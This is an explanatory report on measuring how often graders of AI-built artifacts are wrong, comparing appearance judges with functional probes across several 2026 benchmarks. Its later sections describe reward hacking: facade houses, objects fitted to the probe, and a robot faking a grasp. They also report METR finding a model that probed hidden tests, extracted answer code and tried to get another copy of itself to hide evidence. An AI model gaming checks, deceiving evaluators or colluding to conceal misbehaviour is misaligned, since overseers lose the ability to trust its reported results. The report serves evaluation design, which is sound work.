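If the builders were better and 10% of their pens leaked, 8% of the pens that passed the screenshot check and 1% of those that passed the probe would leak. If the builders were worse and 80% of their pens leaked, the figures would be 76% and 31%. These figures assume that a and b stay the same, but they may change, since a better builder's faults are probably harder to see.

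The rates also depend on which faults the grader planted. If most of the leaky pens had a whole side missing, grading from screenshots would do much better than 75%. A report should therefore give the result for each kind of fault as well as the total.

Forty leaky pens give only a rough estimate of the false-pass rate. With four false passes in 40, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 23%. Even if the probe had passed none of the 40, its false-pass rate could be as high as 7%, by the calculation used earlier for escapes. The difference between three and six false fails could easily be due to chance.

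### A critic that approved bad pyramids

Researchers rarely publish error counts for real graders, but Smyth and Suglia (2025) did so in *VoyagerVision*. VoyagerVision is a Minecraft agent that writes code to carry out its tasks. A component called the critic uses GPT-4o to judge from a screenshot and some game text whether the task succeeded. Smyth and Suglia had the agent try to build each of five structures ten times, then checked the critic's verdicts by hand.

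| Structure | Successes the critic reported | True successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Wall | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Stairs | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Portal | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pyramid | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

Overall, 10% of the critic's passes were wrong, but for pyramids it was two out of four. Smyth and Suglia do not describe what was wrong with those two pyramids. The pyramid had to have three centred tiers, 6, 4 and 2 blocks wide, and a screenshot from where the agent stands cannot show the far side of each tier, whereas it shows almost all of a three-block pole. Four passes are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result suggests looking for more errors in objects that a screenshot shows only in part.

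The table shows no false fails, but it gives only totals, so a wrongly rejected build could cancel out a wrongly accepted one. The critic's instructions make false fails possible. In one of their examples, the screenshot shows no pole, and the critic is supposed to report failure whether the agent did not build the pole or was not looking at it. This is reasonable feedback for an agent that can try again, but a mistake if the question is whether the pole exists.

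A false pass can also cause later failures, because VoyagerVision stores the code in a library when the critic approves a task. The agent may then reuse that code to build more bad pyramids.

The error rate can be much higher when a judge has to predict something it cannot observe. In *Vibe Building*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had AI models design building structures and used a physics simulation to check them against the rules for wind and earthquakes. When a language model judged the designs instead, it passed 49% of them, although only 21% met the rules, and 58% of its passes were false. The researchers took the simulation's verdicts as correct, so their count would not include any fault that the simulation also missed.

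### What BEDD's success label means

In BEDD's recordings of human players, 98% of waterfalls, 95% of pens and 92% of houses are labeled successes. The label shows only that the player ended the attempt by hand. Players were told to quit when they had finished, so the label is reasonable evidence that they thought the task was done, but not that anyone examined the result.

Milani and colleagues found both false successes and false failures. One player ended a cave search in under two seconds, probably by a misclick, and the attempt was labeled a success. In 67 other recordings, a player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the attempt. Several players finished a waterfall and then stared at it for three minutes until time ran out, and their attempts were labeled failures. A short attempt isn't necessarily a false success, since another player found a cave and quit in under three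 seconds.

They estimate that such oddities make up less than 1% of the data, but they found these by sorting the recordings on various measures and looking at the extremes. A player who spends two minutes on a pen, overlooks the log and quits would not stand out on any of those measures, so the error rate for ordinary pens is unknown.

To measure how often the label is wrong, people could review a random sample of the pens, preferably in a saved copy of the world. The sample should draw separately from the successes and the failures. Only about 135 of the 2,708 pen attempts count as failures, so a simple random sample of 100 would contain about five of them, too few to show how often good pens are labeled as failures.

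### When a functional test is wrong

The best-documented errors in functional tests come from software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a fault reported in a real program. An AI model changes the program to fix the fault, and tests that the model does not see then run the program to check whether it behaves correctly.

The tests rejected a lot of good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

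The largest group, 35.5% of the 138 problems, had tests that were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests load a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a model can fix the fault completely and still fail because it gave its function another name. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for things the description did not request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three, so models that fixed only the described fault failed on the other two. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

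The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a model had often failed and where bad tests are most likely to turn up. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not pick. The figure is also a share of problems rather than verdicts. A narrow test still gives the right verdict on a correct solution that happens to use the expected name.

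OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks.

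This audit found strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that covered so little that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review by AI agents chose it for 4.1%. Careful reviewers can therefore disagree about how often a functional test gives false passes.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, looked directly for false passes. It asked maintainers of software projects to review changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and found that they would reject many of them. Maintainers may reject working code because it is badly written, so not every rejection indicates a false pass. METR also had them review the original human fixes, which shows how often they reject work of a known standard. But it did not send them changes that had failed the tests,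 and assumed they would reject all of those. The study therefore could not detect false fails, which OpenAI had found about two weeks earlier.

In another audit, Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, used an AI judge to check SWE-bench Pro's verdicts on 30 tasks. ProPakistani (2026) reported that the tests accepted incorrect solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, while VentureBeat reported that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. These reports agree only if both percentages are shares of all attempts, in which case they add up to 32.5%. If they were shares of the incorrect and correct solutions respectively, the overall error rate could not exceed 24%. The false-pass rate, measured as a share of incorrect solutions, must therefore be higher than 8.5%. The results also call for caution because Datacurve has an interest in them and used an AI judge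 as the reference.

### What carries over to built objects

These percentages don't measure how many pen or door probes are faulty. SWE-bench took its tests from the history of software projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular change. A grader can instead write a probe from the instruction, but the probe can have the same kinds of fault.

| Fault in a coding benchmark | Equivalent for a built object |
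|---|---|
| The test accepts only one way of meeting the requirement | A door test looks for a door block and rejects a house with an open archway |
| The test checks for something the instruction does not request | A house fails because it has no bed |
| The test covers too little | A pen test always starts the cows at the far end, away from the log |
| The instruction is misleading | A waterfall judge looks for a snowball that the agent no longer has to throw |

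The snowball comes from BASALT. The page for the 2022 waterfall judges still described throwing one to take the picture, although agents could by then just end the attempt. One question on the same page was whether the video ended on the waterfall, so most judges probably understood what to look for.

Rerunning a probe helps only with chance errors, such as when a cow never wanders near the log. A door test that cannot recognize an archway will reject the same house every time, just as a narrow software test rejects every fix that uses a name the test doesn't expect. Finding this kind of error requires giving the grader a different artifact.

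Testing a grader on one good example and one bad one is not enough to show how often it is wrong. Each SWE-bench problem includes the program before the repair, which should fail the tests, and the original programmer's fix, which should pass. A test that requires the name "get_annotation" judges both correctly but still rejects other valid fixes. Similarly, a pen probe could pass the grader's own square pen, fail the copy with a missing post, and still be useless for a pen in a pit.

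The grader is also unlikely to think of the unusual designs, having already decided what a pen looks like while writing the probe. Other people's work is a better source. The BEDD recordings show more than 2,700 attempts at a pen. A grader could rebuild some of the oddest ones, confirm by hand which hold animals, and add them to the set.

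## What the two methods find on the same artifacts

Planted faults show which of two grading methods is wrong, while running both methods on ordinary work shows whether builders that do well on looks also do well on function. Four benchmarks from 2026 scored the same artifacts both ways, and function usually got the lower score. It is hard to say how much lower, because the two scores rarely use the same scale.

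### Good-looking objects that are hard to operate

The widest gap is in LMBuild, where Liu and colleagues used twelve measures to grade 30 AI systems on 200 objects. Each general-purpose model received an object's name and a reference picture. It had to design or choose the parts, place them, declare the joints and materials, and give the assembly order.

Two judge models scored aesthetics from pictures of the object rendered in plain gray, so that colour could not hide a clumsy shape. The kinematics score is a computed check of whether the joints move the right parts in the right way. The operability score comes from simulating the whole assembled object, for example to test whether an off-road vehicle can roll and steer through its intended mechanisms.

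| Model | Freedom from collisions | Aesthetics | Functional parts present | Kinematics | Operability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 41.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.6 | 70.7 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 19.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.4 | 69.6 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 69.3 | 44.9 | 42.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.2 | 60.1 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 17.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 49.2 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 11.0 |

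These figures come from the benchmark's main results table, which does not match the paper's text. The text gives best scores in the mid-30s for operability and slightly above 50 for kinematics, but the highest values in the table are 22.1 and 42.7. The table is the safer source because it lists a value for each system.

In every row, the parts rarely collide and the object looks reasonable, but it often lacks parts it needs or cannot move as it should. For example, a desk can have handsome drawer fronts but no joint that lets the drawers slide.

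### What a score of 71 or 19 means

A point on the appearance scale is not worth the same as a point on the function scale, so the scores don't show that GPT-6 Astra is almost four times as good at looks as at function.

The judge models gave aesthetics grades from 1 to 10, which Liu and colleagues then stretched to match the ratings of human volunteers. If h is the average grade converted to a range from 0 to 1, so that h = (grade − 1)/9, the published score is

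100 × (h − 0.3741) / (0.7251 − 0.3741),

with anything below 0 or above 100 cut off. A grade of about 4.4 therefore becomes 0, and a grade of about 7.5 already earns full marks. Astra's 71.2 corresponds to an original grade of roughly 6.6 out of 10.

The kinematics scale is much harsher. For each joint, the program multiplies six numbers between 0 and 1, which cover the joint's type, axis direction, position and range, the set of parts that move with it, and whether the movement is free of obstructions. An otherwise correct door that opens only half as far as it should and hits something in two of the eight positions tested scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.75, or 37.5 out of 100. Averaging the six numbers would give it 87.5.

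Multiplying makes sense for a hinge, since a door that turns about the wrong axis is useless even if it does well on everything else. But it means a few moderate faults can produce a low kinematics score, while a moderate fault in an object's looks lowers its score much less.

Even a single judge can give function scores that are far apart. In *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs that build and run mechanisms in Blender, a 3D design tool. The judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the static structure from 0 to 10, then used frames from the running animation to grade the mechanism on the same scale. The mechanism grade covered the motion of the parts and, for chains of mechanisms, whether each stage actually set off the next.

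The two best systems worked inside coding tools, Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.1.

| What the model had to build | Astra: structure | Astra: mechanism | Fable: structure | Fable: mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, from a picture | 7.16 | 6.32 | 6.44 | 5.68 |
| A chain of mechanisms, from a visual reference | 5.33 | 5.25 | 4.45 | 4.08 |
| A chain, from a list of components | 5.67 | 6.11 | 5.21 | 5.70 |
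| A working scene, from a written goal | 6.28 | 5.82 | 5.83 | 5.17 |

The gap here is small, and it is reversed in the third row. In the last task, the judge also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the scene met each condition in the written goal. Astra's scenes met 90% of the conditions, but their mechanisms averaged 5.82 out of 10. One grader could report from the same animations that function lagged behind structure, and another that it was well ahead.

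These mechanism grades are also weaker evidence of function than a probe would be. Nobody touches the chain while it runs, so the judge sees whatever motion the builder's program produces. If the program moved a ball along a fixed path, the frames could look the same as if a falling domino had pushed it. A grader could test this by removing the domino and checking whether the ball still moves.

### Mechanisms that work one at a time

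A function score also depends on how much of an activity the grader tests. In Frontier3DBench, Lin and colleagues had 11 models each build 15 interactive worlds, then tested all 165 in three ways.

| Test | What it checks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Local mechanisms | Each mechanism is present, has an effect when a player uses it, and ignores a player who is out of reach | 83.08 |
| Motion clearance | Moving parts do not cut into other parts of the world | 20.82 |
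| Workflows and states | A player can complete the whole activity and leave the world in the required state | 30.26 |

A grader who ran only the local tests would think the worlds were nearly finished. Part of the local score of 83 comes from how points are assigned. A mechanism earns 20% of the points for being present, 50% for having an effect, and 30% for not responding to a distant player. A button connected to nothing is present and never responds, so it could earn half the points unless the evaluator withholds them from mechanisms that have no effect.

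However, the dead buttons cannot explain most of the score. A mechanism can earn at most 50 points for being present and ignoring distant players, so the average score for having an effect must be at least 66 out of 100. Mechanisms usually did something when a player used them.

The clearance test checks how a part moves. Suppose a house door opens when someone presses a button, but its outer edge passes through the porch wall. The local test records that the door opened. In a game engine, a character may still be able to walk in, so a grader who only requires a working entrance could ignore the fault. A real door would jam. The problem rarely arises in Minecraft, where a door turns within its own square.

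The workflow score is low partly because small weaknesses add up over a long activity. Other faults appear only when steps are done in sequence. For example, a local test may confirm that a lever opens a gate, but end before the player walks to the next area and the gate closes again.

The choice of tests can even change whether the worlds score higher on looks or on function. With Lin and colleagues' weights, the three averages combine into an interaction score of about 49. The average world scored 46 overall, so the other components, mostly a judge model's grades for looks, must have averaged about 45. On these figures, the worlds scored slightly higher on function than on looks. Without the local tests, the interaction score would be 26, and the worlds would score much higher on looks than on function.

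### Whether the rankings differ

Ranking the builders separately on each measure avoids some of this trouble. A harsh scale that takes 20 points off every score, or halves every score, doesn't change the builders' order.

The order can still change if a scale is harsher on some scores than on others. Suppose one builder's two doors score 60 and 60, and another's score 100 and 10. The first builder has the higher average, 60 against 55. If the grader squares each score and divides by 100, the first builder's doors score 36 and 36 and the second's score 100 and 1, so the second builder now has the higher average, 50.5 against 36. Multiplying several factors together, as the joint score does, can have a similar effect. Changing the scale is therefore less likely to affect a ranking based on averages than a comparison of points, but it can affect both.

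On LMBuild, models rank in mostly the same order by looks as by function. Across the 19 general-purpose models, the rank correlation between aesthetics and operability is 0.84 (1 would mean identical orders), calculated from the published table. Part of this agreement may come from builds that failed altogether, since Liu and colleagues gave them zero on every measure.

The agreement disappears among the best four. Their order is Astra, Sol, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 on aesthetics, and Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Astra, Sol on operability. But less than 2 points separate the four on aesthetics and 3 on operability, so another 200 objects might well produce a different order. Pictures would be enough to tell a strong builder from a weak one on this benchmark, but not to choose among the strongest.

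The contrast is sharper for specialized systems such as Cube3D, which generates 3D shapes. It had the highest aesthetics score of all 30 systems, 82.2, but a kinematics score of 3.8. The low score is partly due to the test setup, because Cube3D does not produce joints and Liu and colleagues used a separate program to infer them from the finished shape. Still, someone choosing from pictures alone would have picked Cube3D over every model in the table above.

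On the interactive worlds in Frontier3DBench, two of the leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, ranked in a different order on each measure. Sol led 55.5 to 53.8 on visual quality, while Opus led 62.8 to 61.4 on task fulfilment. This is weak evidence that the two methods rank models differently, because the gaps are small and task fulfilment combines the interaction tests with more grades for appearance.

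A reversal in ExeWorldBench came instead from programs that did not run. When the models wrote their programs without a coding tool, Fable 5.1 beat Astra on structure in the task with a list of components (4.38 to 4.08) but lost to it on mechanism (2.75 to 3.34). About 14% of Astra's programs did not run even after repairs, and these scored zero on both measures. Among the programs that ran, Astra led on both structure (4.76 to 4.38) and mechanism (3.90 to 2.75). The zeros obscured the quality of the working programs, as the invalid blueprints did in MineAnyBuild.

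The clearest disagreement comes from 3D GameDev Arena. Besides running the functional tests described earlier, which use no images, Bai and colleagues had an AI agent play each game and record its key moments. A judge model compared the recordings with those of four fixed reference games to score how well the 3D world presents what matters. It also graded playability, meaning whether actions get a clear response and the player knows what to do next. People also played pairs of games built for the same task, without knowing which model had built each, and voted for the better one.

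| Builder | Functional tests | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

Astra and Kimi K3 are practically tied on the functional tests, but Astra is 16 points ahead on presentation, and people strongly preferred its games. The preference score is the expected share of wins against an average opponent. The four scores imply that people would favour Astra's game over Kimi K3's in about 82% of direct comparisons, counting ties as half. This contrast doesn't depend on matching one scale to another, because the two builders are compared within each measure.

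Bai and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the models checked their work. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on type checks and isolated tests of the code, neither of which displays the game. Astra and Sol spent about 90% of theirs on full builds and checks in a running browser. The explanation is plausible because a type check would not reveal a badly placed camera. But the comparison covers only four builders, each using a different model, and GLM-5.3 divided its debugging almost exactly as Kimi K3 did yet scored lowest on the functional tests.

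Another of their conclusions, that the gap between the best and worst builders widens as the measure gets closer to the player, depends more on the scales. The gap grows from less than 15 points on the functional tests to more than 40 in human preference, but a vote records only which game is better, not by how much. A game that everyone found very slightly better would win every vote and score 100 against 0, even if the two games differed by a single point on the functional tests. The wider gap may therefore be due more to how votes are scored than to differences between the games.

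People also preferred GLM-5.3's games to Kimi K3's, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the functional tests and on both playtesting measures. The margin is modest compared with Astra's lead, but it is a reason not to treat playtesting by an agent as a substitute for players. The judge model saw short, silent clips of moments chosen in advance, while the voters played the games.

### Comparing like with like

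The best evidence about function comes from changing one thing and measuring how a single score changes. Liu and colleagues added a description of each object's functions, drawn from Wikipedia, to the instruction. For a desk, the longer instruction required drawers that slide from fully closed to fully extended. On average, operability rose by 12.0 points and the score for having the necessary parts rose by 10.3. Letting the models inspect and revise their work over three rounds improved overall results by only about 2%.

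A gain of 12 points is large when the best score without the description is 22.1. It also suggests that the original comparison was uneven, because the builder had a reference picture that showed how the object should look but no description of how it should work. Some of the gap between looks and function therefore came from what the instructions left out, not from what the models were able to build.

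Peng and colleagues compared mechanism grades for chains of different lengths. For Astra without a coding tool and Fable in Claude Code, grades at 13 stages were about a fifth of those for short chains. Grades for Astra in Codex fell least. Because the judge and the scale were the same for all lengths, the decline is good evidence that longer chains are harder to get right.

They also divided the conditions in the written goals into those about the initial state, the behaviour and the final state. Models without a coding tool generally met the conditions on the initial state more often than those on behaviour or the final state. This comparison is close to a fair test of appearance against function, because a picture of the first frame could show whether the scene starts correctly, whereas the final state depends on everything in between. One judge gave all the answers, each a yes or no.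 The conditions on the final state may, however, have been more demanding.

To compare scores on two different scales, a grader can first score some artifacts known to be good. Suppose ten pens that players have used for months average 90 for looks and 60 for function, perhaps because the function score deducts points for every awkward step at the gate. An agent whose pens score 70 for looks and 55 for function is 20 points below the players' pens on looks and only 5 below on function, even though its function score is the lower of the two. But 5 points on one scale may matter more than 20 on the other, so the grader should also check why the agent's pens lost those points.

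### Matching the scores artifact by artifact

The main results of all four benchmarks are averages for each builder, so they don't show whether the good-looking artifacts are the ones that work. Suppose ten of an agent's twenty pens look sound in screenshots, and ten hold their cows. The agent averages 50% for looks and 50% for function whether these are the same ten pens or two separate sets of ten. But judging the pens by screenshots would give the right answer for every pen in the first case and the wrong answer for every pen in the second.

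A strong correlation between looks and security across builders doesn't show that a grader can use pictures to choose between one model's pens. More capable models may build fences that are both better-looking and more secure, even if looks don't predict leaks among the pens of any one model.

The grader can record the appearance grade and the probe result for each pen, then count four groups: pens that look sound and hold their cows, pens that look sound but leak, pens that look faulty but hold, and pens that look faulty and leak. The pens that look sound but leak deserve the closest inspection because they reveal faults that don't show in the pictures. The pens that look faulty but hold may be unusual designs, or the probe may have missed a leak.

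This requires a judge that is accurate about individual artifacts, which is harder than being accurate on average. Liu and colleagues had four volunteers rate 90 objects from six systems. On objects they had not used to adjust the scores, the automatic aesthetics scores ranked the systems much as the volunteers did, with a correlation of 0.83. Agreement about individual objects was positive but weaker. Such a judge would wrongly put some pens in the group that looks sound but leaks because it misread their pictures, so a person should check the pictures before blaming the method.

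## How a builder can pass without doing the task

A measured false-pass rate applies to builders like those in the test set, which mostly tried to follow the instruction and sometimes made mistakes. The rate can rise sharply once someone trains an agent against the grader, because training reinforces whatever earns a pass, including faults the grader cannot detect.

Suppose a grader judges each house from one picture, taken from the village path. Of an agent's first 100 houses, 99 are complete and one is a facade, a front wall with a door and windows and nothing behind it. Complete houses pass 80% of the time. Facades pass 90% of the time, because the agent puts all its effort into the visible wall. The developer repeatedly retrains the agent to imitate the houses that passed. If each new batch has the same mix as the houses that passed before it, every round multiplies the ratio of facades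 to complete houses by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after 39 rounds. After 60 rounds, 92% of the houses are facades.

This can happen without anyone planning it and without training. A developer who has an agent build twenty houses and submits the highest-scoring one is more likely to submit a facade than a developer who has it build only one. Simple measures are especially easy to exploit, which is why Milani and colleagues warn against training agents on BEDD's click and key-press counts. An agent could match the 180 clicks of a typical house recording by clicking at the ground.

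Feedback can have a similar effect within a few rounds. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise its written answers using comments from a judge model. When the judge had not seen the material the answers had to respect, the answers ended up worse than they started at both following instructions and answering questions, and the loss in following instructions grew with each round. A builder revising a house could likewise drift from the village's style if the judge advising it has no pictures of the neighbouring houses.

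### Failure, exploitation and deception

An agent may leave only a facade in the saved world for different reasons. If it meant to build a whole house and ran out of time, the facade is an honest failure. If training favoured facades because they passed, it is accidental exploitation. If the agent worked out where the camera would be and left out the other walls so that the grader would believe the house was complete, it is deliberate deception. The house fails in every case, and the blocks may be identical, but the remedies differ. Developers can address an honest failure by improving the builder and exploitation by improving the grader. Deception is also a reason to doubt everything else the agent reports about its work.

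Giving the agent more time helps to show why it built only a front wall. An agent that ran out of time will add the missing walls, while one that learned to build facades will stop at the front wall again. Deception is harder to establish because it depends on what the agent was trying to make the grader believe, and evidence of that is more likely to be in the agent's reasoning or messages than in the blocks it placed.

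OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of an agent exploiting appearance-based grading. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The system built a model of their preferences and trained an agent to satisfy it. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

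People comparing the robot's attempts favored hand positions that looked like a grasp, so training made those positions more common. OpenAI wrote of agents that "trick the evaluators", but the robot did not need to know that people were watching. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. People still judged only what the camera showed, so another visual illusion could have fooled them.

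### Judges that reward polish

A facade relies on what a picture leaves out, but judge models can also be swayed by irrelevant features of the picture. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to score how well 500 computer-generated images matched their instructions. They then altered the images in ways that didn't improve the match, such as brightening them, adding black borders or drawing boxes around the objects. All eight judges inflated their scores for altered images, in all five subject areas. Writing the instruction across the image was the most consistently effective change. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool, and prompts designed to counter the effect helped only partly.

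This is a reason for a Minecraft grader to take every picture at the same time of day and to remove any signs with writing from the copy of the world. Both precautions are easy, though removing signs is a problem if the instruction asks for one.

The text that comes with a picture can matter as much. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 more recent judge models a picture, a question about it, a proposed answer and sometimes an explanation supporting that answer.

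| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion. It also made them accept more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On average, the judges became more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones did not clearly change.

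Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of questions. Cautioning the judge, or having it answer the question first, gave limited protection that varied by model. Withholding the builder's account of its work is safer. If the judge needs to know where the gate is, the grader can find it in the stored blocks.

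*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing (2026)* describes a related weakness, in which judges prefer the more informative of two answers even when the picture does not support it. In one example, a model asked directly recognized that a picture did not reveal a name, but it did not account for this when judging answers. A model that can detect a fault may therefore still leave it out of the grade.

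Because researchers supplied the misleading material in these experiments, the results show that judges have weaknesses, but not that builders will find them. Evidence from training addresses that question more directly. *When Interfaces Speak (2026)* describes training a model to build web forms, with a judge model scoring the code and an outline of the rendered page. The judge could give high scores to plausible-looking forms whose controls could not submit what the user wanted. Testing each form properly required a simulated user to fill it in and a second agent to carry out the request, which took too many resources to do for every training attempt.

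The researchers instead ran the full test on a sample and compared the results with the judge's scores. Another model, Claude Opus 5, used the mismatches to revise the scoring rules twice. It first tried each revision on stored forms, so any change in the scores came from the rules, not the builder. After training with the revised rules, the system completed 36.0% of its sessions, up from 27.7% before this stage. Some of that gain might also have come from training with the original rules.

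Training on looks doesn't always produce fakes. *UI2Code^N (2025)* trained a model to reproduce web pages by comparing how its attempts looked. The model could have matched the picture by fixing every element at an exact position on the screen, which makes the code brittle. The paper checked for this shortcut and concluded that it did not explain the improvement.

### Objects fitted to the probe

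A probe tests only some of the ways people will use an artifact, and training can fit the artifact to those uses. Suppose the instruction asks for a pen for farm animals, but the grader always releases adult cows. A builder could leave all four corner posts out of the seven-block pen described earlier, using 20 posts instead of 24. The pen would still hold every cow, but a chicken could escape.

A door probe with a fixed route has a similar weakness. If the character always walks from the same spot outside to the same spot inside, a house could pass with a narrow passage between those spots and solid dirt everywhere else. A house with a button on each side of the door could pass with only the outside button wired if the grader never presses the inside one. A lamp circuit that works once and never resets would pass a test that presses its button once.

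An honest builder could leave any of these faults by mistake. But an agent optimized to pass the probe may leave the same fault in every artifact it builds, and rerunning that probe will never reveal it.

*WebUIProof (2026)*, a web benchmark, defines a training score intended to make pages that look good but don't work less rewarding. The score adds two things to a grade for visual polish. The first is the success rate of an agent that clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves around the site. The second is a small bonus for code with a realistic structure and responses to user input, to discourage pages that only "look okay". The bonus could itself become a target, since code can respond to a click without doing anything useful. Raising the agent's success rate without making the controls work is harder.

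### Scoring the attempts that cheated

How a grader treats attempts found to have exploited the test can change the result more than anything else. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It reports results as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone.

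In some attempts, Sol's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent setup.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
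| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares 11.3 hours to the result for Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour figure is almost seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

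Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The same could happen with pens. Suppose an agent makes 20 pens, of which 8 pass properly, 7 fail and 5 pass only because they fit the probe. Its pass rate is 40% if the five count as failures, 65% if they count as successes and 53% if the grader leaves them out. The 53% is a fair estimate of the agent's ability only if the sites of those five pens were no harder than the rest, but an agent may be more likely to exploit the test where honest building is difficult.

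A grader who wants to know how many usable pens the agent delivered should count the five as failures and report how many there were. If the agent read the checker's code but then built a sound pen, the pen meets the instruction. But the result doesn't show what the agent can build without that help, so the grader should set the task again with a new probe.

These figures also count any cheating that the evaluators missed as success. METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model appears to cheat less, it may only have become better at hiding its cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

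### Defences and what they cost

Varying the probe is the most direct defence against an object fitted to it. The grader can randomly choose the animals, their starting squares, the route through the house and the number of button presses, within what the instruction covers. This requires more trials. If a pen must hold five kinds of animal and each needs 29 ten-minute trials, the test takes about 24 hours of game time.

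In Frontier3DBench, Lin and colleagues run each object's program four times, save every result in two formats and base the score for fine detail on the worst of the eight versions. This prevents one lucky run from hiding a fault, but it also penalizes honest builders whose programs are slightly unreliable. If each run has an independent 95% chance of success, all four succeed only 81% of the time.

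Builders are also less able to tailor their work to the tests if they know only the requirements. Hiding the requirements too would be a mistake, since Liu and colleagues found that describing an object's functions improved the results. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Choubey, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to training a small model to build web pages. The model could run a tool that checked some of the measures, with loose thresholds. Hidden graders scored the finished page on all the admitted measures, with thresholds specific to the task.

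The researchers tracked how much better the model did on the visible checks than on the hidden ones, because a growing gap would suggest that it was fitting the visible checks. The gap reached 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they attribute to the tool being available throughout training. Hidden tests similarly become less secret with use, because every score a builder receives reveals something about the test. In Frontier3DBench, an agent whose submission fails to run sees the error message but no scores before it tries again. Secret tests also make it harder for a builder to challenge an unfair grade.

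Unannounced probes can affect training without covering every artifact. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the grader sends a character into a random share f of the houses, and this probe fails every facade it enters and passes every complete house. Facades then pass 0.9(1 − f) of the time, which is less than the 0.8 pass rate of complete houses if f is more than 1/9. If the grader probes one house in five, the ratio of facades to complete houses falls by 10% a round, from 1 to 1 at the start to about 1 to 99 after 44 rounds. Occasional probes are not enough for a final grade, though, because at that rate four facades in five would not be probed.

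When judging appearance, the grader should choose the views, or at least add some to the builder's own. The waterfall task is a partial exception, because choosing a pleasing view is part of the task. A judge can grade the builder's final frame for composition while the grader uses other views to check the waterfall itself. Extra views take more work to produce and judge, and builders can learn a fixed set of camera positions just as they can learn a fixed route. The grader can vary a few angles, but should use the same ones for every builder in a comparison.

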